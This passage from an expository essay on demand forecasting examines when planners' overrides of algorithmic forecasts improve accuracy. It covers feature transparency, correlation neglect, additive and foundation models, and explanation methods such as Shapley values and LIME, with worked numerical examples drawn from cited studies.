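A more likely explanation is what the merchants were allowed to change. Suppose an inventory system forecasts demand for 1,000 brake pads and orders 1,080, because a missed sale costs more than a leftover pad. A merchant learns that a garage chain will buy 100 more. If she changes the forecast to 1,100, the system orders about 1,180. If she changes the order itself to 1,100, she unintentionally removes the safety margin. Changing the forecast lets her add what she knows about demand while the system still accounts for the costs. Neither experiment compared these two kinds of override, so this explanation is an inference from how the experiments were set up.

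*Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* offers some indirect support, though it concerns forecasts rather than stock decisions. In a laboratory experiment combined with a field study, an algorithm that learned how much weight to give human judgment produced more accurate forecasts than people who adjusted the model's forecast directly. Here too, people did better when they contributed what they knew and left the final calculation to the algorithm.

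The range of products could also have affected the averages. Kesavan and colleagues ranked products by the previous year's gross margin (unit margin times units sold) and split them into ten equal groups. Overrides raised profit in the top three groups and reduced it in three of the lower ones, though the evidence for one of those reductions was weak. The top group supplied about 66% of the total net gain, and the top three together supplied 107%, because losses in other groups offset part of their gains. The same merchants could therefore have lost money on average if they had worked mainly on low-margin parts.

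This matters for a company with too many forecasts to review. On these figures, merchants could have ignored 70% of the products and still earned slightly more than they did by reviewing them all. Kesavan and colleagues use margin as a measure of motivation because they assume merchants take more care when more money is at stake.

### What the merchants seem to have known

The web appendix also contains a test of whether the merchants added real information. Let *ε* be the model's error, meaning its forecast minus demand, and let *η* be the merchant's override. The variance of the final error is

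var(*ε* + *η*) = var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2 cov(*ε*, *η*).

Overrides add variance of their own (the middle term). The covariance is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Overrides reduce the total only if the covariance is below −½ var(*η*). This condition is the average version of the rule that demand must differ from the baseline by more than half the override.

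The merchants' overrides easily passed that threshold. Their variance was 2,361, so the covariance had to be below −1,181, and it was −2,065. Dividing the covariance by the variance shows that for every 100 units by which merchants changed a forecast, the change needed to correct the model's error was about 87 units on average. At 50 units, the overrides would have neither improved nor worsened the forecast overall.

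Their average change was only 0.32 units, so they did not achieve this by shifting every forecast up or down. Kesavan and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the merchants had private information. But a merchant who had noticed which kinds of part the model tended to get wrong would produce the same pattern, and she could have learned that from a report on the model's past errors.

This kind of knowledge can help more with growing products because the model makes larger errors on them, but their demand is also noisier and gives planners more chances to misread it. A spare-parts merchant may be able to foresee rising demand from the number and age of the cars on the road, while a forecaster with a new shampoo may have nothing comparable. This could be why people did well with growing products in spare parts but badly with new products in Revilla and colleagues' experiment. "New"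 and "growing" are also different categories, since demand for a part can keep growing for years after its launch. A company should not decide whether to allow overrides based on a product's age alone.

Kesavan and colleagues also found that overrides could add more profit without improving accuracy more. Overrides added significantly more profit for products from large suppliers than for products from small ones, but reduced forecast error by similar, statistically insignificant amounts for both.

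### Promotions and pressure

The most common reason planners give for an override is a promotion, and they often have plenty of information about it. Much of that information has no known predictive value. In two experiments for *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, Fildes and colleagues gave forecasters a baseline forecast, the average sales increase from past promotions and other facts. Forecasters strayed from the average because of the other facts, even though the average was the best guide they had.

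The most recent promotion often distracts planners. If 20 past promotions raised sales by an average of 50% and the next one raises them by 80%, the average of all 21 is only 51.4%. A planner who expects another 80% is treating one result as if it outweighed the other 20. A story about why a campaign will be special can mislead planners in the same way, because they tend to think about its details and forget how similar campaigns turned out.

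Giving planners a forecast that already includes the effect of a promotion can help, but only if they realise the effect is included. Fahimnia and colleagues summarise research showing both outcomes. In an experiment by De Baets and Harvey, forecasters who received statistical forecasts with the promotion effects fully included lost almost all of their bias, and their random error fell by 20%. Sroginis, Fildes and Kourentzes found that forecasters working with promotional models often misread the information, adjusted too much and reduced accuracy.

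Service-level targets can distort overrides too. A service level is the share of periods in which a company aims not to run out of stock. It should affect how much the company orders, but not how much it expects customers to buy. Fahimnia and colleagues tested targets of 85% and 98.5% in an experiment with 313 people, more than 85% of them experienced forecasters. Participants were more likely to overestimate demand during promotions when the target was high. In earlier experiments by Fahimnia and others, service levels influenced forecasts even when participants were told to predict the most likely demand and earned more for accuracy.

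Pressure from colleagues is harder to study in a laboratory. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports retailer research which found that overrides could make forecasts worse when managers were influenced by stakeholder pressure and badly designed incentives. The American Accounting Association's *The Folly of Forecasting* summarises a study of one possible remedy, in which a manufacturer asked forecasters to break their sales forecasts down into specific sources of demand. Forecast error fell, and so did some employees' tendency to inflate forecasts for their own ends. A salesperson may find it harder to defend 300 extra units if she has to name the customers who will buy them. This remedy would work even without an explanation of the model's forecast, because it requires people to explain their own.

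### Conditions for a good override

The table lists the main conditions that make an override more or less likely to help, and what an explanation of the forecast could add in each case.

| Condition | Effect on the case for an override | Evidence | Could an explanation help the planner recognise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to make a large cut | Favors it | Fildes and colleagues (six studies); Khosrowabadi and colleagues | No, she can see this herself |
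| She wants to make a large increase | Against, unless the evidence is strong | Khosrowabadi and colleagues | Partly, by showing which increases the forecast already includes |
| She wants to make a small change | Against | Fildes and colleagues (four companies) | No |
| She has useful information the model lacks | Favors it | Kesavan and colleagues | Yes, by showing what the model uses |
| The product is established and the forecast is for 13 weeks ahead | Favors it | Revilla and colleagues | No, company records show this |
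| The product is new or still growing | Disputed: against for new consumer goods, in favor for growing spare parts | Revilla and colleagues; Kesavan and Kushwaha; Kesavan and colleagues | Partly, by showing how little history the model has |
| The product earns a high gross margin | Favors it, for profit | Kesavan and colleagues | No |
| Her reason is one recent promotion or a story about the next one | Against | Fildes and colleagues (promotions) | Yes, by showing the average effect in the forecast |
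| Sales staff want a higher number | Against | *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* | No |
| The service-level target is high | Against raising the forecast for this reason | Fahimnia and colleagues | Only by making clear that the forecast is of expected demand |

A company can check many of these conditions without explaining the model. It already knows the size and direction of an override, the product's margin and how long the product has been on sale, so its software could flag every large increase for a second opinion.

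The weak use of private information in the six pooled studies could have two causes. If planners had little information worth adding, an explanation could at best have persuaded them to leave more forecasts alone. If they had useful information but didn't know which of it the model lacked, a list of the model's inputs might have been enough to show them what to add.

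## Telling planners which data the model uses

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tested something close to such a list in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (working paper, 2022; *Management Science*, 2026). They asked people online to forecast demand with help from an algorithm that lacked one of the relevant facts about each product. In their second experiment, they told some participants which fact the algorithm used, but not how it turned that fact into a forecast. A company can provide this kind of information, called feature transparency, for any model, even one whose calculations nobody can follow.

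### The constant-weight hypothesis

The fan planner always enters the midpoint, which is one form of what Balakrishnan and colleagues call naïve advice weighting. They hypothesize that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, with about the same weighting whether or not they have valuable private information.

If they are right, a manager who finds both over-reliance and under-reliance in the override log doesn't need to assume that some planners trust the model blindly and others distrust it.

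To test the hypothesis, researchers need to know when a person has something to add. In a company that is usually a matter of opinion, but in an experiment the researchers can decide it. Balakrishnan and colleagues used a demand equation with two features of each product, A and B:

demand = 131 + 1.6A + 0.75B + noise.

The algorithm uses only A, so B is the participant's private information. For a product with A = 50, the algorithm predicts 131 + 80 = 211, whatever the value of B. If B is 4, expected demand is 214 and the prediction is only 3 too low. If B is 100, expected demand is 286 and it is 75 too low.

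A hypothetical planner, on her own, guesses 235 and 265 for these two products, so she is off by 21 each time. She always gives the model a weight of 0.4. The table compares this habit with four alternatives, with each error measured against expected demand.

| What the planner enters | B = 4 | Error | B = 100 | Error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own guess | 235 | 21 | 265 | 21 | 21 |
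| The model's forecast | 211 | 3 | 211 | 75 | 39 |
| Average with a weight of 0.4 on the model | 225.4 | 11.4 | 243.4 | 42.6 | 27 |
| Whichever source is better each time | 211 | 3 | 265 | 21 | 12 |
| The model's forecast plus the effect of B | 214 | 0 | 286 | 0 | 0 |

Her habit of moving the same share of the way towards the model's forecast on both products gives a higher mean error than ignoring the model would. It improves her forecast for the first product but worsens it for the second, where the model is badly wrong.

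On the second product, no average of the model's forecast (211) and her own (265) could have given her the right answer, because 286 is higher than both. She would have needed a weight on advice of about −0.39, which means moving away from the model's forecast. Telling her to "trust the model less" on products like this one can at best get her back to 265.

In the last row of the table, she no longer uses her own forecast and only adds her estimate of B's effect to the model's figure. Her estimate doesn't have to be exact. If she thinks B adds 60 units instead of 75, she enters 271 and misses by 15. Any addition below 150 leaves her closer to expected demand than the model's figure.

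Averaging is still reasonable for a planner who cannot tell the two kinds of product apart. With these numbers, a constant weight of 0.4 gives a lower mean error than always following the model or always following her own guess if between about 21% and 31% of products have the high value of B. Outside that range, one of those two policies does better. Choosing the better source for each product beats all three policies for any mix of products, but she can only do that if she knows which data the model lacks.

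### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, 359 participants in three groups predicted demand for 20 products with access to the algorithm's predictions. Balakrishnan and colleagues found the bias they had expected, and estimate that it raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. Eliminating that increase would cut error by 17% to 38%.

In the second experiment, which had 521 participants, Balakrishnan and colleagues told one group nothing about the algorithm, told another that it used only Feature A, and told a third how much data it had learned from. The group that knew about Feature A had about 25% lower error. Knowing the size of the training set brought no statistically significant improvement.

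A trial of explanations needs a control for mere reassurance, and the third group provided it. Knowing the size of the training set can't help anyone decide which predictions to change, because it is the same for every product. This information didn't produce a clear gain, which suggests that participants benefited from what they learned about Feature A. A direct comparison of the two informed groups would provide stronger evidence, since a significant effect in one group and an insignificant effect in the other don't prove that the groups differ.

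Balakrishnan and colleagues report that feature transparency made people more discriminating in how they deviated from the algorithm. Persuasion alone could also have lowered the average error, but it would not have had this effect.

The published version adds a third experiment, testing an intervention meant to move people away from averaging altogether. The intervention encouraged them to deviate from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information, as in the last row of the table, and reduced error by 34%. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* offers an explanation. Its theory and experiments indicate that people add random error when they also process the data the algorithm already uses. The 34% and the 25% come from different experiments, so the difference between them does not reliably show how much the extra intervention added.

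These results suggest that planners can override a model well without knowing how it calculates its output. Participants did not know how the algorithm calculated its output, but they still overrode it better once they knew which feature it used. The second experiment had no group that saw the calculation, so it leaves open whether a fuller explanation would have helped more, though the algorithm was so simple that there was little left to explain.

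### Correlation neglect

A constant weight also appears in the theory of correlation neglect, the error of counting evidence twice when a person and an AI share it. Amin and colleagues measure the overlap between a person and an AI as

λ = facts the AI uses that the person already has / all facts the AI uses.

At λ = 0, all of the AI's evidence is new to her. At λ = 1, none of it is.

Suppose a planner has two equally reliable indications of next week's demand for fans. Advance orders suggest 1,000 and last year's sales suggest 1,300, so she expects 1,150. The model uses only last year's sales and forecasts 1,300. This forecast adds no new evidence, so she should stay at 1,150. If she mistakes it for a third indication, she averages 1,000, 1,300 and 1,300 and enters 1,200, which gives last year's sales two-thirds of the weight. If the errors of the two indications are independent and equally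 large on average, this mistake raises her expected squared error by 11%.

Whether the AI does harm depends on the overlap and on how well informed it is compared with the person. Let *τ*ₕ and *τ*ₐ be the precision of the person's estimate and of the AI's, where precision means one divided by the variance of the errors. For a person who neglects the correlation and has no other prior view of demand, Amin and colleagues' formulas imply that seeing the AI's output makes her less accurate if

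λ > ½ (1 + *τ*ₐ / *τ*ₕ).

If the overlap λ between the AI's information and the planner's is below one half, the AI helps her however weak it is. The fan model has half the planner's precision, which raises the threshold to 0.75, but its overlap is 1, so it doesn't help her. With a list of the model's inputs, she could see that its forecast of 1,300 restates one of her two indications.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to yes-or-no decisions. It shows that a rational person changes the weight she gives an AI as the overlap changes, while one who neglects the correlation does not. This resembles what Balakrishnan and colleagues found, and both accounts imply that people need to know which information they share with the model.

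The two accounts differ, though. In the A/B example, the planner has both A and B, so λ is 1 for both products. When B rises from 4 to 100, the overlap stays the same, but B, which only she knows, becomes more important. She also has everything the algorithm uses, so it is useful to her only because people make mistakes when they turn A into a forecast. The theory assumes that people process their own evidence correctly. Correlation neglect therefore explains why planners double count better than it explains the full 25% improvement.

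Direct evidence that people neglect the correlation is also mixed. Kong and colleagues analysed data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, two language models from 2024. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight a rational person would have. The AI's information overlapped too little with people's own to estimate well whether they took the overlap into account. The theory also implies that giving the AI too little weight can partly protect people who neglect the correlation, because they then count the shared evidence less heavily the second time.

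An experiment with professional radiologists provides firmer support. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. An early abstract, reproduced in *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, attributes the lack of average improvement to the radiologists giving the AI too little weight relative to their own information and failing to account for the correlation between the two.

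Overconfidence is a rival explanation for the first of those errors. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in a fact-checking task that people responded too little to an AI, more because they overestimated the precision of their own information than because they underestimated the AI. A list of inputs may do little for an overconfident planner on a product with B = 4, because she learns that the model uses A but still believes that she can forecast from A better than it can. The list could still help her with B = 100, where she can see from it that the model has left something out. If overconfidence is the main problem, the list should help mostly on products where the planner has private information. A company could check this by comparing the two kinds of product in its override log.

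### Hundreds of inputs

Participants who heard that the algorithm used only Feature A could tell immediately that it left out Feature B. But a retailer's demand model may have hundreds of inputs, many of them variants of the same data, such as sales one week ago, two weeks ago and a year ago. A planner who has heard about a rival's closure would have to search the whole list to see whether any input covers it, and she may not understand the variable names.

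Planners would find a list of causes of demand easier to use than a list of variables. For the fans, it might show that the model uses the retailer's own prices, its promotion calendar and the weather forecast, and omits competitors' prices, shop closures and orders that customers have mentioned but not placed. No company can list everything its model omits, but the list can start with the reasons planners give most often in the override log.

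Software could instead show only a few important inputs for each product. This saves reading time but makes the inputs harder to interpret. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) study algorithms that show a person a few features of a case but no prediction. They distinguish between a sophisticated reader, who considers how the algorithm chose the features, and a naive one, who learns only from the values shown.

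Suppose software displays the five inputs furthest from their normal levels, and the price of a fan is not among them. A sophisticated planner infers that the price is close to normal, while a naive one infers nothing about it. A planner could also conclude that the model doesn't use prices at all. This would do more damage, because she would then raise the forecast for a small discount that the model has already included. A short list should therefore come with a clear statement that the model uses other inputs too, and a quick way to look them up.

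A complete list of inputs can mislead in the opposite direction when the data are out of date. Suppose the model uses the promotion calendar, but the company last loaded it on Sunday and the sales team agreed a new promotion on Tuesday. A planner who reads that the model includes promotions will leave the forecast alone, although it doesn't account for the new one. This problem can't arise in the A/B example, because the algorithm always has the correct value of A. In a company, planners need to see which promotions the model's data include for the relevant product and week, and when the data were last updated.

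### Inputs that stand in for others

Even a complete and current list can lead planners to double count, because a model can pick up part of the effect of a variable it doesn't use. The algorithm in the example adds nothing for B, but if B tended to rise with A, a model fitted to past sales would attribute part of B's effect to A. A planner who then adjusted for the full effect of B would count that part twice.

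Suppose that B averages 0.8 times A across the products in the sales history. Each extra unit of A then goes along with 1.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 2.2 extra units of demand, so a model fitted to A alone would predict

131 + 2.2A.

When A is 50, the model forecasts 241 units, which includes 30 for the typical B of 40. A planner is told, correctly, that the model uses only A. She sees that B is 100, adds the full 0.75 × 100 = 75 units and enters 316. Expected demand is 286, so her forecast is 30 units too high. She should have added 0.75 × (100 − 40) = 45.

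The mistake is worse in one respect when B is low, because the planner adjusts the forecast in the wrong direction. If B is 4, expected demand is 214 and the forecast of 241 is 27 too high, because the model in effect uses an average B. The planner should subtract 27, but if she follows the list, she adds 3 units for B.

A planner should therefore adjust only for the part of her private information that nobody could have predicted from the model's inputs. Amin and colleagues remove from the AI's evidence whatever overlaps with the person's, and call the remainder the innovation. The same reasoning applies to the person's evidence. But a planner can't calculate her remainder from a list of the model's inputs, because she needs to know what value B typically had for the products like this one that the model was trained on.

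Recent sales are an especially awkward input to explain, because they reflect almost anything that has already begun to affect demand. In an invented example, a rival shop's closure raises weekly demand for fans from 1,000 to 1,200. The model has no data on competitors, but its forecast still rises because each week it closes 30% of the gap between its last forecast and actual sales.

| Weeks since the closure | Model's forecast | Increase still missing | Forecast if the planner adds 200 |
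|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 1,060 | 140 | 1,260 |
| 2 | 1,102 | 98 | 1,302 |
| 4 | 1,152 | 48 | 1,352 |

At the start, the planner is right to add 200. Four weeks later, adding 200 makes her forecast 152 too high, while the model's unadjusted forecast is only 48 too low. The statement that the model has no data on competitors is true in every row.

For events that have already started, a list of inputs should mention that recent sales will gradually include their effect. A planner can compare the current baseline with the baseline from before the event. If it has risen by 152 and nothing else has changed, 48 of the 200 she expects remain to be added. For future events with no earlier counterpart, such as a first order from a new customer, recent sales include none of the effect, so the simple rule of adding what the model lacks works much better.

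### Online participants and working planners

The participants in these experiments had no colleagues pressing for higher numbers. A list of inputs won't remove that pressure in a company, but a colleague who has read the list can point out when a planner counts a promotion twice.

The planner in the A/B example also has unusually good private information, since they know the exact value of B and B has the same effect on every product. Real planners may have only a rumour that a customer will order more. Feature transparency can show them that the model doesn't include the rumour, but it doesn't help them judge whether the rumour is true. It could even encourage them to act on the rumour, since the list of features confirms that the model has missed something.

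The starting point also differs. To average, a person needs two numbers, her own and the model's. The participants made a prediction for every product, but the forecasters at the retailer with 26,000 forecasts a week could not have formed their own view of each one, and they left about 92% of them unchanged. The constant-weight hypothesis fits a planner who works out a forecast before looking at the model's. A planner who starts from the baseline and looks for reasons to change it may rely on the model too much throughout. If so, the list would help mainly by reminding her what to look for.

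How much planners gain from a list of the model's inputs also depends on what they already know. Some have worked with the same model for years and could name its main inputs. Others may have learned them from a predecessor, before the company changed the model. Before building anything, a company can check with a short quiz that lists ten possible causes of demand and asks planners which ones the model uses. If nearly everyone answers correctly, planners would learn little from a list.

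## Computing the reasons behind a single forecast

A planner can learn from a list of inputs that the model uses the promotion calendar, but not how many units the model has added for next week's promotion. If she knows the promotion will be larger than usual, she needs that number so that she adds only the units the model hasn't already included. A local explanation provides it by breaking one forecast into contributions from its inputs. The reliability of this breakdown depends on how the software produces it.

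### Forecasts that are already sums

Some models calculate a forecast by adding up parts, so the software only has to display them. Prophet, a forecasting tool from Meta, uses the formula

forecast = trend + seasonal effects + effects of holidays and other events.

Feddersen used Prophet to forecast sales of food products at Walmart and showed some participants in his experiment the parts of each forecast. One display covered Monday, 30 May 2016, which was Memorial Day, a US public holiday.

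| Part of the forecast | Units |
|---|---|
| General level of sales | 72 |
| Time of year | −28.4 |
| Monday | −16.5 |
| Memorial Day | +43.1 |
| Forecast | about 70 |

A planner who sees only the total might notice that 70 is close to the general level of sales and conclude that the model has ignored the holiday. If she adds 40 units for it and enters 110, she counts the holiday twice, because the breakdown shows that the model has already added 43.1. If she has good reason to expect the holiday to add 60 units this year, she should raise the forecast by about 17. She could not have worked out that figure from a list of inputs.

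These parts are the model's actual calculation, but the model may have divided the total between them badly. Memorial Day always falls in the last week of May, and the Walmart data cover little more than five years, so Prophet has little data for separating the holiday's effect from that of the time of year. The forecast would be the same with −10 for the time of year and +24.7 for the holiday.

The planner can check the split by subtracting the 43.1 for Memorial Day from the forecast, which leaves about 27 for an ordinary Monday in late May. If such Mondays usually sell about 45, the model subtracts too much for the time of year, and part of the 43.1 makes up for that. Her own estimate would then be 45 plus 40 for the holiday, or 85, so she could justify adding 15 to the forecast even though the display already includes a large figure for Memorial Day.

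### Neural networks that end in a sum

Prophet's readable formula can make its forecasts less accurate. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* reports that, in tests on data from three retailers, Prophet had larger average errors than exponential smoothing, a standard method that uses only past sales.

The models in the paper's title keep the sum but let neural networks decide how large each part should be. One network estimates the general level of sales from the product's history. Each input that should have its own visible effect, such as the weekday or a promotion, gets another network, which estimates a coefficient for that input on that day:

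forecast = level + Σ (coefficient × value of the input).

The company ranks these inputs, and each network receives its own input and those ranked below it. In the tests, the order from lowest to highest was weekday, price, promotion and holiday. The promotion effect can therefore differ between a Tuesday and a Saturday, but the weekday effect does not depend on promotions.

The table gives the average error for each retailer. The paper divides each product's errors by the standard deviation of its sales, so that products of different sizes count equally. The Temporal Fusion Transformer is a neural network without the additive restriction.

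| Retailer | Additive network | Temporal Fusion Transformer | Exponential smoothing | Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | 0.571 | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.838 |
| Favorita (Ecuador) | 0.430 | 0.413 | 0.591 | 0.643 |
| A medium-sized retailer | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.647 | 0.674 |

On these data, a readable final step reduced accuracy slightly or not at all. But the tests covered only products with high and fairly steady sales, and the researchers did not tune the competing network, which might have done better if they had. The additive network also tended to do badly after sudden changes in the level of sales.

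The ranking affects how the display divides credit between events. Suppose a promotion alone adds 30 units, a holiday alone adds 40, and the two together add 50. The display gives the promotion 30 and the holiday 20 if the holiday is ranked higher, but 10 and 40 if the ranking is reversed. A planner who knows that the holiday is worth 40 and sees 20 might add 20 units to a forecast that is already right. She should look at the total for all the events on that day before she adjusts one effect.

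The additive form can also reveal missing information that the planner can supply. In one Favorita forecast, the data showed no promotion on a single day between several promotion days. Sales stayed high that day, but the additive network added nothing for promotions because it multiplied the coefficient by zero. A planner who knew that the shop would leave its displays up could have seen the zero and raised the forecast.

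*PatchDecomp* (Tomioka and Yoshimura, 2026) applies the additive idea to the sales history itself. Its network cuts the history and any outside variables into short stretches and builds the forecast from each stretch's contribution. It was about as accurate as other recent methods on several benchmark datasets. With such a model, the fan planner could see how much the week of the hotel chain's bulk purchase had added to this year's forecast.

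### Shapley values

Most machine-learning models do not end in a sum, so software has to construct the contributions afterwards. The best-known method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Here the inputs are the players and the forecast is the payoff. The contribution of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ].

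In this formula, *n* is the number of inputs, *S* is any set of inputs that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the size of that set, and *f*(*S*) is the forecast from the inputs in *S* alone. The sum runs over every possible *S*. In effect, the software adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much the forecast changes when it adds *i*.

With two inputs the calculation fits on the back of an envelope. Suppose a model gives these forecasts for fans:

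| Inputs available to the model | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Neither | 800 |
| Promotion calendar | 950 |
| Price | 900 |
| Both | 1,000 |

The promotion calendar adds 150 units if it comes first and 100 if it comes second, so its contribution is the average, 125. The price adds 100 units if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its contribution is 75. Together they account for the 200 units between 800 and 1,000.

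Shapley values always add up in this way, whatever the model, so the correct total is no evidence that the individual values are useful. The promotion's value of 125 also isn't necessarily how much the forecast would fall if the marketing team cancelled the promotion. The model's forecast from the price alone is only 100 lower, and even that may not be the forecast for a week without a promotion, because a forecast made without the calendar may include the chance of one. If the promotion is cancelled, the planner should enter the cancellation in the calendar and run the forecast again.

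The number of sets doubles with every input, so 20 inputs require more than a million forecasts. Software therefore usually estimates Shapley values from a sample, which makes them vary from run to run. Most models also cannot run with an input missing, so the software usually fills the gap with values from other cases. *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can create unrealistic combinations. For instance, the model might have to forecast demand during a July heatwave with January's sales history.

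### Inputs that move together

If a retailer discounts fans in every promotion and at no other time, no model can learn from its sales which of the two attracts customers. These three models would make identical forecasts, with each input equal to 1 in a promotion week and 0 otherwise:

| Model | Promotion's contribution | Discount's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 800 + 200 × promotion | 200 | 0 |
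| 800 + 200 × discount | 0 | 200 |
| 800 + 100 × promotion + 100 × discount | 100 | 100 |

A planner with the second model sees a contribution of zero for the promotion, adds 200 fans to the forecast and orders 200 too many. The paper on additive networks warns of a similar problem when a product's price changes only during promotions: the model may overestimate the promotion's effect and then show a small price cut as reducing sales.

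The remedy is to treat such inputs as one group and show a single figure of 200 for "promotion and discount". A company can find the groups by retraining the model on slightly different periods. If the contributions of two inputs change a lot while their sum and the forecast stay about the same, the inputs belong in one group.

### Compared with what?

Every contribution is a difference from some reference case. Suppose each extra degree of temperature sells 20 more fans and next week will average 25°C. The weather contributes 260 fans compared with the yearly average of 12°C, but only 60 compared with an average July week at 22°C. A planner who expects the hot spell to add 150 fans to normal July sales would leave the forecast alone, or even lower it, if she saw the 260. With the July reference, she would see that the model has added only 60.

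Additive models have reference cases too. The additive networks treat one weekday as the standard and show no effect for it. If Monday were the standard day in the Memorial Day display, the level would be 55.5 instead of 72, and Monday's effect would be zero. A planner might then lower the forecast because it is a Monday, even though the level already reflects Monday's lower demand.

A label such as "+60 compared with an average July week" prevents this mistake, as long as the planner measures her own estimate from the same starting point.

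### LIME and faithfulness

Another method, LIME, replaces the model with a simpler one that behaves similarly near the forecast in question. *Enriching Artificial Intelligence Explanations with Knowledge Fragments* (Rožanec, Trajkova and colleagues, 2022) describes it briefly. The software makes many small changes to the inputs and records how the forecast responds. It then fits a linear formula to the results, and its coefficients serve as the explanation.

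An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually does. LIME can fail here when the model does not behave like a straight line. Suppose a model has learned that shoppers respond strongly to a fan price below £20:

| Price | £18 | £19 | £20 | £21 | £22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1,200 | 1,190 | 1,000 | 990 | 980 |

The current price is £20. A line fitted to the three middle prices falls by 100 fans per pound, and a line fitted to all five falls by 64. If the price rises to £22, a planner using the first line subtracts 200 fans from the forecast, and one using the second subtracts 128. The model's own forecast falls by 20.

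The company can test an explanation's faithfulness directly by changing an input, rerunning the model and comparing the new forecast with what the explanation implied. It should also produce the explanation several times for the same forecast, because LIME alters the inputs at random and its results can differ between runs. If the contributions vary enough to change the planner's decision, she shouldn't use them.

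Randomly changing individual weeks in a sales history can also destroy the seasonal pattern that the model relies on. *NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) instead alters the history in ways that preserve its structure. It explains each future period separately, because the weeks that matter most for tomorrow's forecast may matter little for next month's. It checks its explanations for faithfulness and stability, and uses the stability check to identify conditions in which users should interpret them with caution.

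### Large pretrained forecasting models

Companies can now also use time series foundation models, which are large networks trained on many unrelated series. Such a model can forecast demand for a product it was not trained on from that product's history, and recent ones also accept inputs such as prices and holidays. The paper *Chronos-2* (2025) reports that the model of the same name forecast weekly store sales at Rossmann, a European drugstore chain, substantially more accurately when it received information on promotions and holidays.

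Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS can forecast with inputs missing, which makes Shapley values easier to calculate. In *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) withheld inputs from both models, so they did not have to fill the gaps with invented combinations of inputs. They forecast electricity use in a German region from past use, temperature, sunshine and a marker for Sundays and public holidays. They split past use into four periods, which made seven groups with the other three inputs. Each explanation therefore took 128 forecasts, one for each combination of groups.

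Each explanation took about 5 seconds with Chronos-2 and 367 seconds with TabPFN-TS. At those speeds, a retailer with 26,000 forecasts a week would need about 37 hours to explain them one after another with Chronos-2, and 110 days with TabPFN-TS. The retailer could reduce this time by using more machines or by explaining only the forecasts that a planner opens.

The two models were about equally accurate but used the holiday marker differently. TabPFN-TS relied on it to predict low electricity use on Sundays, whereas Chronos-2 derived the weekly pattern mostly from past use. A small contribution from an input therefore doesn't prove that the forecast leaves out its effect. If a shop runs a promotion every fourth week, a model may learn the pattern from past sales, and the promotion calendar will seem to contribute almost nothing. Before raising the forecast for a promotion, the planner should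 check whether it already rises in promotion weeks.

A model can also receive an input and make poor use of it. Kreusel and colleagues extended Hertel and colleagues' method to two more models and tested different ways of coding the calendar, using hourly data from energy, transport, traffic and water. Chronos-2's error on holidays was only 9% lower than without any calendar information when the calendar was coded in a common format, with a separate yes-or-no input for each hour and weekday plus a marker for holidays. The error was 45% lower when the model received typical past values for each kind of day instead. A list of inputs would include holidays in both cases, but a breakdown could show the planner that the model has hardly reacted to one.

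Other researchers study what happens inside these networks. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) extracted thousands of internal features from an older Chronos model and switched off several hundred of them, one at a time. Every removal made the forecasts worse, so the model was using them. But Mishra could not assign a meaning to 82.8% of all the extracted features, and a planner could do little with the rest.

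### Contributions and causes

Suppose a retailer usually discounts fans during heatwaves. It sells 300 more fans in discount weeks than in other weeks, 100 because of the discount and 200 because of the heat. A model with data on prices but not on weather will attribute all 300 to the discount. If the retailer cancels a discount in a hot week, a planner who treats that contribution as the discount's causal effect will cut the forecast by 300, but sales will fall by only 100.

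The 300 is a correct account of the model's calculation, but it misleads the planner when she uses it to predict what would happen if she changed the plan. Even the direction can be wrong. If a retailer has raised prices whenever it expected strong demand, a model may learn that higher prices go with higher sales.

Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, tested whether pretrained models mistake an input's association with the outcome for its effect. Bai simulated histories in which a hidden factor affected both an input, such as a price, and the outcome, and others in which the input varied independently of that factor. The input's true effect was 1 in both, so a model that had identified it would give the same estimate for both. Chronos-2's estimate was on average 0.77 higher after the first kind of history. When Bai gave the model the hidden factor's values, including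 future ones, the difference should have disappeared, but it was still 0.40.

A planner cannot fix this by shrinking every contribution, because on two physical systems the models responded too weakly to changes in their inputs. Bai reduced the gap by 52–61% with some extra training on simulated experiments, but that training made ordinary forecasts 1–3% less accurate. None of these tests used retail data.

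Before acting on an input's contribution to a forecast, a planner should find out who sets that input and why. If the marketing team looks at the weather to decide when to discount fans, the contribution shown for the discount mixes the effects of the discount and the weather. The company could estimate the discount's effect better by discounting fans in randomly chosen shops.

Plans unlike anything in the sales history are harder still. *Chronos-2* (2026), a later paper on the same model, describes a forecast for a product on permanent promotion, which had never occurred in the product's history. The model predicted high sales but gave a much wider range of possible outcomes. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) measures how accurate pretrained models remain when their inputs take unfamiliar values.

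### News and background knowledge

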